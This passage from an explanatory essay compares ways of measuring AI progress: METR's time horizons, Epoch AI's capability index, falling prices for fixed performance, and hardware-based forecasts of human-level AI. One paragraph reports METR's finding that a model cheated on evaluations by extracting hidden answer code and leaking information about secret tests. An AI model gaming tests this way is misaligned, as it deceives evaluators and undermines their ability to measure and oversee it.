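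The 50% threshold looks generous, since most employers would want a worker who succeeds more often than that. Raising it to 80% makes the horizon much shorter but hardly changes its growth rate in the original study, where the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

### From two seconds to a working week

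In January, METR (2026) published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revised set of results based on 228 tasks. The table combines these results with the original estimate for GPT-2 and with later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
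| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. A 20% reduction is less than a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the fastest rate METR has measured.

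How fast the horizon grows depends on the period and, to a lesser extent, on the tasks:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4x |
| 2019 to 2025, January 2026 table | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023, January 2026 table | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9x |
| Since 2024, January 2026 table | 89 days | 17x |

The 89-day doubling time has attracted the most attention and is the least reliable. It rests on few models, and the original tasks give 109 days for the same period. METR's new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Later data haven't changed the longer trends much. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129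 days since 2023, taken from a METR results file that runs to April 2026.

The recent pace surprised even people who follow these measurements closely. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, although she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

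### When the tasks run out

METR can measure a model well only if it has some tasks the model can complete and some it can't, and it has few long tasks. The January set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR called the set nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, with an upper end more than twelve times the lower. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little to show where its ability ended. He thinks no one can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. METR now warns that its January tasks can't give reliable results above 16 hours.

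Another weakness is that models can cheat, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In its June summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

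METR's estimate of the horizon gets longer as it counts more of these runs as successes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and METR considers none of these values reliable. The two ends are 4.6 doublings apart, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would.

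METR replaced its tasks again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for the new set, which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. This fits the older figures reasonably well, as the horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, doubling every four months. The agreement is only approximate because the figures come from different sets of tasks.

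### Tidy tests and real work

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR also looked at other fields and found similar exponential trends, but with horizons of very different lengths. A two-hour horizon in programming therefore doesn't mean that a model can do two hours of any office job.

The tasks are also unusually tidy. A program checks the answer, nothing changes unless the model changes it, and a single mistake is rarely fatal. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource that the worker has to use efficiently. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This is good evidence that messiness need not slow the trend, though even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

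Results on the November tasks were less encouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, said this didn't surprise him. These results show where models fell short in 2026, but they show little about how fast models are improving at judgment, because there is no earlier series to compare them with.

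OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can be used to convert each pair of figures into a rough horizon, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

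| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are only indicative, because a curve through two points always fits. They suggest that the 50% horizon in real work doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks but from a far lower level, while the 80% horizon barely changed. If that is right, the agents learned to complete more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and the original finding that both horizons grow at the same rate doesn't hold for OpenAI's own research.

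The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion from the same kind of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon in real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after correcting for vague instructions and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and he argues that the gap is widening.

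Part of the gap may arise because the two sets of figures measure different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, they resemble the times of METR's maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors. A working week on METR's tasks is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes above, just within that range. At 80% success the gap is too large to explain this way. OpenAI's figures may also understate progress. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder tasks, success rates rise more slowly than ability.

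### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI doesn't need human times. Epoch AI estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, from nothing but the scores. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that

score = σ( α · (C − D) )

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

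A small example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with *α* = 1:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |
| Model C | not tested | 88% |

If model A's ability is set to 0 and it scores 50% on the old benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is also 0. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which corresponds to a gap of about 2 between ability and difficulty, so its ability is about 2. It scores 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also about 2. Model C scores 88% on the new benchmark, so its ability is about 4. Models A and C can be compared because model B has scores on both benchmarks. With many models and benchmarks, the scores never agree perfectly, so Epoch AI chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all of them together. It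 then converts the abilities to the ECI's scale.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The values shift a little when Epoch AI adds data. For example, a later edition gives o1 a score of 142.7. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Its newer estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The faster pace has lasted, with the best score rising by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

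The index avoids some of METR's difficulties because it can use any benchmark, not only software tasks, and doesn't depend on guesses about how long a person would take. But it has the faults of the benchmarks it uses, including contamination, and it shares METR's bias towards tasks with clear answers. A point on the index is also harder to picture than a four-hour task.

### One exponential and one straight line

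In the formulas behind both charts, a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, so ability in its formula is the logarithm of the model's time horizon. In Epoch AI's formula, ability is *C*. If ability rises by a fixed amount every year, the ECI rises in a straight line, while METR's time horizon grows by a fixed factor each year.

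Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew 61-fold, or by 5.9 doublings, and the ECI rose by 24.2 points, or about four points per doubling. Naam's rule of thumb is about five points per doubling for the 80% horizon. At these rates, an ECI gain of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 3.3 to 4 months, close to METR's latest figure. The two measures don't independently confirm each other, because both organisations test the same companies' models and rely heavily on tasks that a program can check.

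Taking logarithms or exponentials turns one chart into the other, so neither shape alone settles whether AI is growing exponentially. METR has some grounds for preferring its own chart. It found that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Time also looks like a natural unit, because it has a true zero and two hours is twice one hour.

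But difficulty doesn't add up the way hours of work do. METR itself counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A real thousand-hour task has parts that depend on each other. So a model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI systems. He dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier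 than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The best models crossed that easy stretch during 2024, so some of that year's apparent acceleration may be due to the tasks. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May, has a horizon of about 5 minutes. According to Lee, o1 reached 40 minutes in December. The easy stretch can't explain the growth that followed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from one hour to about 12, doubling every 97 days, in a range where Fithian's relationship is close to the one METR assumes. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is 144 days, well below the original 207.

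Time horizons could grow exponentially without a dramatic change in ability. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate *λ* per hour that the task would take a person. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is e^(−λt), and its 50% horizon is ln 2 / λ. Each time the error rate halves, the horizon doubles. On this account, METR's chart shows errors becoming steadily rarer. The account is too simple, because it implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the measured 80% horizons were shorter than that. This would be expected if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest they do.

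The time horizon could also shoot up because of how it is defined. Kwa and colleagues note that a future system with general human-level ability could technically have an infinite time horizon, if it could complete tasks of any length. To reach infinity, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially, even if ability was rising no faster than before.

### Whether chips sped up too

If cheaper hardware drives AI progress, price-performance should show a matching acceleration. At first glance it does, since Epoch AI's figures were flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled by the end of 2025.

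The timing is a problem for this explanation. Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI's pace to April 2024, slightly before the chips improved, and new chips can raise scores only after developers install them and train models on them. But a date taken from a fitted trend can easily be wrong by several months, so the size of the effect is a better test.

Higher spending, longer runs and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by about 10.7 a year, if algorithms improve 3x a year. If price-performance also went from no growth to doubling every 18 months (1.59x a year), the growth rate of effective compute, measured in logarithms, would rise from ln 10.7 to ln 10.7 + ln 1.59, an increase of about a fifth. In the model behind the ECI, ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so the ECI should also have sped up by about a fifth, but Epoch AI found that it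 sped up by 90%.

Even that overstates the role of chips, because the jump followed a flat period. Price-performance grew 49% a year over 2023 to 2025 as a whole, not far above the longer-run rate of 35 to 40%, and the estimate's uncertainty interval includes that rate. The hardware curve has no bend around 2024 that would explain the bend in the AI curves.

A more likely cause is the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which OpenAI first released late in 2024. Kwa and colleagues had listed training models to act as agents as one thing that might speed up the trend. The timing doesn't match exactly here either, because the fitted change in the ECI came several months before that release, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

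### A second acceleration inside Anthropic

METR now believes that progress at Anthropic has sped up again. It sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its central estimate, as thezvi quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes three unreleased Anthropic models.

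For the argument about hardware, the cause of the speed-up matters more than the rate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out more computing power as the source, although Anthropic is certainly using more of it. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If so, AI progress has nearly doubled in pace for a reason that charts of calculations per dollar could not have shown.

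Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the estimate covers only well-specified tests. It also quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much". Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its rivals, so part of its rapid progress was catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That conflicts with METR's view of the cause, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the missing evidence.

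No comparable jump appears at OpenAI. iXBT reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. That is 17% above Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year since late 2024, while a doubling would be 28 points a year. Epoch AI's public series shows no doubling either, but it excludes unreleased models, and thezvi argues that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when those are included.

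## The price of a fixed level of AI performance

Kurzweil's charts track how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. The closest equivalent for AI tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding a unit for ability, because a test only has to show whether a model reaches that level. Progress can then be measured in dollars, and halving the price means the same thing at $20 as at 20 cents.

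By most estimates, the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls much faster than the price of computing. Estimates of the yearly decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold, mainly because researchers choose different performance levels, periods and definitions of price.

### From $20 to 7 cents

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. To build a price series, researchers choose a benchmark score, list the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each model that is cheaper than every earlier one on the list. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using an average price that gives input tokens three times the weight of output tokens.

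One series starts with GPT-3.5, which scored 64.8% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
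| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes the same two endpoints from Stanford's AI Index 2025, which describes the fall in price as more than 280-fold. That averages about 22-fold a year, but the first tenfold drop took only three months, and from March 2023 the price fell about eightfold a year. The last model in the table is also better, with a score of 75%.

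### Why the range is so wide

Epoch AI fitted a trend line for each benchmark and score level and found that prices fell between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The 9x is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, which is the series above without its first row. The 900x is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. That trend rests on only four models, released between May and December 2024. The price fell 63-fold in those seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900x is an extrapolation of that trend to a full year.

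When Epoch AI excluded data from before 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. Epoch AI took this as a sign that price declines had sped up, though contamination could have contributed by inflating the scores of small, cheap models. In February 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that the series was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination and wasn't ideal evidence, and instead gave a very rough estimate of 5x to 10x a year.

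### Price per token and price per task

The original series also leaves out reasoning models, because a price per token makes them look cheaper than they are. What a buyer pays for a task is

cost per task = price per token × tokens used

If a new model costs half as much per token but generates ten times as many tokens before it answers, the task costs five times as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and concentrates on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

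| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

The programming result is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall in price. Overall, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall 5x to 10x a year, far below Epoch AI's original median. Their reasons for the difference include the extra tokens, a later period and many more models.

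Token use can also fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. According to Epoch AI, the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A series of token prices would therefore have shown a rise, even though the same performance became cheaper.

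Epoch AI has since published a series that accounts for the number of tokens used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* summarises the report, in which Luke Emberson and David Roodman cover five benchmarks of mathematics, science and puzzles. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. In the report's most striking example, o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. At the average rate, a drop of that size would take about two and a half years.

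Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives the report's average price declines as 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75x and 5x a year. This helps explain why series that cover only a few months after a model's release show the fastest declines.

Emberson and Roodman compare their result with the price of computing, which fell by a factor of 1.51 a year from 1940 to 2001. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* objects that the comparison stops in 2001. Adding recent data would change little, because the price-performance of AI chips has recently grown at almost the same rate, by a factor of 1.49 a year.

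### The best models cost more to run

The newest AI abilities are getting more expensive even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3x and 18x a year. Both trends can occur together. For example, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, reaching the record score costs ten times as much as before.

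Some progress on benchmarks comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models at equal cost, GPQA Diamond scores among the best-value models rose only about half as fast as without this adjustment. In mathematics and programming, the same adjustment reduced the measured rate of progress by only 15 to 20%.

Rising cost per task can also mean that the tasks have grown. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more computing on work of the same size. Using a model costs 1% of the job's value whether it takes $50 to do a job worth $5,000 or 50 cents to do one worth $50. In another analysis, Redwood Research capped AI's costs at fixed fractions of what a person would cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second, and found that the length of task models could complete grew just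 as fast as without the caps. This is good evidence that the rise in time horizons doesn't depend on AI's costs growing relative to a person's, at least on tasks like those tested.

### Prices across the whole market

Tracking the cheapest model at each capability level overstates what most customers save, since few switch whenever a cheaper model appears. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers much more of the market. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability.

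From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's index fell by about 40% a year, so a dollar bought 1.7x as much each year. The 95% interval for that gain is 1.1x to 2.4x, so the index may not have fallen any faster than the price of computing. An index that follows each model's own price falls by only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and buyers gain mostly when a better model arrives at a similar price.

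| Measure | Gain per dollar per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 21 months |
| Epoch AI, tokens at a fixed score | 50x (9x to 900x) | 2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, benchmark runs at a fixed score | 5x to 10x | 4 to 5 months |
| Emberson and Roodman, tasks at a fixed score | 13x | 3 months |
| Zhu, tokens across the market | 1.7x (1.1x to 2.4x) | 16 months |

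Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and the others. When he instead tracked the cheapest model that met a set capability level, the yearly gain was still only 1.6x or 2.3x, depending on the level. His prices also cover a different period, and because they are per token, they miss savings from models that need fewer tokens. Nobody has yet reconciled the two kinds of estimate.

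Zhu's result depends on the start and end months because prices fell in steps. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. Prices showed no clear decline from January to July 2026. Starting one month later lowers the estimated decline from 40% to 35% a year. Ending one month later raises it to 52%, but Zhu's price source changed that month, and the median price of models in both sources stayed the same.

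The problem of units also applies here, because the index uses the distances between models on the capability scale as well as their order. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the yearly price decline under one of his methods fell from 59% to 32%.

In the August version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use per task grew faster than token prices fell. He withdrew the claim in November. His three estimates cover different periods. Two show a rise and one shows a fall, but all three intervals are consistent with no change. The counts of tokens per task come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. His data therefore neither support the claim nor contradict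 Emberson and Roodman's 13x figure.

List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by September. Some of that drop may reflect a shift to less advanced models, since the most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023.

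### What makes existing abilities cheaper

Chips get cheaper, and models need less computing for the same result. Distillation, which trains small models on the output of large ones, gives similar scores with far fewer calculations per token. Developers can also improve the software that runs models and train the models to reason more concisely. Competition can force sellers to accept lower profit margins.

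To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so many companies can sell access to the same one, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the gain from cheaper hardware leaves the contribution of better methods. If prices for all models fell faster than open-weight prices, competition may explain the difference. The table shows these calculations for their rates, with the shares worked out using logarithms.

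| Source of the fall in price | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (Mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4x a year, 21% | 1.4x a year, 15% |
| Better methods, including smaller models | 3.2x a year, 70% | 3.3x a year, 48% |
| Competition (remainder) | 1.2x a year, 9% | 2.5x a year, 37% |
| Total | 5.3x a year | 11.7x a year |

Cheaper hardware accounts for at most about a fifth of the decline. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the figure for methods is close to the rate of algorithmic progress in training, about 3x a year, which is somewhat reassuring because the two figures come from different data.

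The split between methods and competition is much less certain. The interval for methods runs from 1.5x to 6.8x on the science test, and the competition figure is only what the other factors leave unexplained. Epoch AI looked for evidence that shrinking profit margins had lowered prices and found nothing clear. The available data also can't separate the effect of smaller models from that of other improvements in method.

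Cheaper hardware probably accounts for more of the price decline the longer models have had an ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31x a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7x. Cheaper chips would account for about two thirds of the slower decline. Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities, however developers train them. If so, the price of each ability should eventually fall little faster than the price of computing.

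### Abilities that have no price yet

A price series for a given level of performance starts when a model first reaches that level. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4's MMLU score of 86% first appears in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens, when GPT-3.5's level already cost $2. Nobody could have predicted from the falling price of GPT-3.5's level when a model would reach GPT-4's level or what it would cost.

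This limitation applies less to hardware curves. Calculations add up, so a hardware curve can be used to price amounts of computing that nobody has bought, whereas a customer in 2022 couldn't get GPT-4's abilities by paying for a thousand copies of GPT-3.5. Letting a model compute for longer improves its performance somewhat, as with o3's $3,000 puzzles, but only up to the limits of the existing model.

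The series are more useful for estimating how soon an ability will spread once it exists. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI system that can do a difficult programming job at a cost of $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by Epoch AI's Ben Cottier, concludes that safety evaluators have to pay high prices to study a new ability while it is still expensive, because many people will soon be able to afford it.

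## What each kind of curve forecasts

A forecaster can predict when human-level AI will arrive by extrapolating either the price-performance of hardware or a measure of AI itself. Neither trend has a predefined point for human-level AI, so the forecaster must also choose a threshold. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from that choice, and most of the rest is about how long the growth can last.

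### Dates from hardware

In 1993 the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of hardware. The thirty years ended in 2023, although Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* gives his full range as 2005 to 2030.

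Moravec allowed more time for software. He expected cheap machines to have enough computing power in the 2020s, but his 1999 book *Robot* predicted robots with human-like reasoning around 2040, after robots comparable to lizards, mice and monkeys. He could not derive the length of that gap from any hardware trend.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, six years after the date when, by his formula, $1,000 would buy as much computing as a human brain performs. He based his date for the singularity, 2045, on a larger amount of computing. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains combined. The curve doesn't show why the singularity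 should come at a billion times that estimate rather than a thousand or a trillion. If the computing that $1,000 buys grew by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, it would not reach 10^26 calculations per second until the 2090s.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam works through a hardware forecast to show what it leaves out. He describes an IBM supercomputer that had simulated 1.6 billion neurons at 1/600 of their natural speed. A human brain has about 60 times as many neurons, so simulating one at full speed would take roughly 37,000 times as much computing. Naam assumed that computing would improve a hundredfold per decade, which would close the gap in about 23 years, and he put the date at 2035 to 2040. But the simulation would still require a map of a brain's wiring, which researchers could get only by cutting a dead brain into thin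 slices. Nobody knew how much detail to copy, either. The IBM simulation left out glial cells, which outnumber neurons and contribute to thinking.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most thorough forecast of this type is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a model that could transform the economy with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. That date depends on algorithmic progress and willingness to spend as well as on hardware prices.

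Cotra based her threshold on comparisons with biology. Her lowest estimate is the computing a brain does while a person grows up, and her highest is the computing done by all nervous systems in the course of evolution:

- lifetime: 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP
- evolution: 10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

She gave most weight to the estimates in between. For these, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain and used scaling laws to work out how much training it needs. Her median date was about 2050.

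Developers have already passed the lowest threshold, the lifetime estimate. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much computing and Grok 4 about 500 times, yet neither has the general abilities of an adult. Cotra had given that estimate little weight, so this doesn't count against her. The growth rates she used have turned out too low, especially for algorithms.

| Factor | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimates |
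|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles every 1.7 to 2.1 years |
| Computing needed for a fixed result | Halves every 2 to 3 years | Halves in less than 8 months |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 years | $490 million in 2025, growing 3.5x a year |

Suppose, for example, the threshold is 10^34 FLOP with 2020's methods, which is well inside Cotra's range. If methods improve 3x a year, Grok 4's effective compute in mid-2025 was 5 × 10^26 × 3^5, or about 1.2 × 10^29. The effective compute of the largest runs then has to grow another 80,000-fold. At Cotra's rates, it grows about 2.5x a year and reaches the threshold around 2038. At the recent rate of 15x a year, it gets there in late 2029, but only if spending keeps growing as fast as it has. A threshold a hundred times higher would add five years at Cotra's rates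 and 20 months at the recent rate.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. One reason was that she now used a lower bar, because AI that could automate AI research might be enough to set off the larger changes. Chip prices did not justify a shift that large.

### From 12 hours to a working month

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is a more direct way to forecast. In July 2025, METR's Megan Kinniment expected the horizon to reach a month of work (167 hours) by early 2030, according to 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*. She assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every seven months.

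In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The number of doublings from there to a working month is

log2(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

| Starting point | Doubling time | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 4 months | May 2027 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 207 days (METR's original trend) | April 2028 |
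| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months (METR's newer tasks) | April 2027 |

Even the slowest of these rates now gives a date well before 2030. The dates are close together because few doublings remain. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that growth will return to a doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. If the time horizon is 40 hours in September, that slowdown would delay when it reaches a working month only from April to July 2027.

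The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the starting point is right. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so at four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month between July 2026 and October 2027. The calculation also allows for a 50% failure rate. If the horizon at 80% success stays about a fifth as long, it would reach a month about nine months later, but OpenAI's figures from its own research suggest that reliability may be improving more slowly than this assumes.

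A month of work on METR's tidy software tasks also differs from a month of work in a job. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that METR's original study is little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The article notes that by 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. The extrapolation predicts when AI will reach a given test result, but someone still has to decide which result would amount to general ability.

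### From time horizons to automated research

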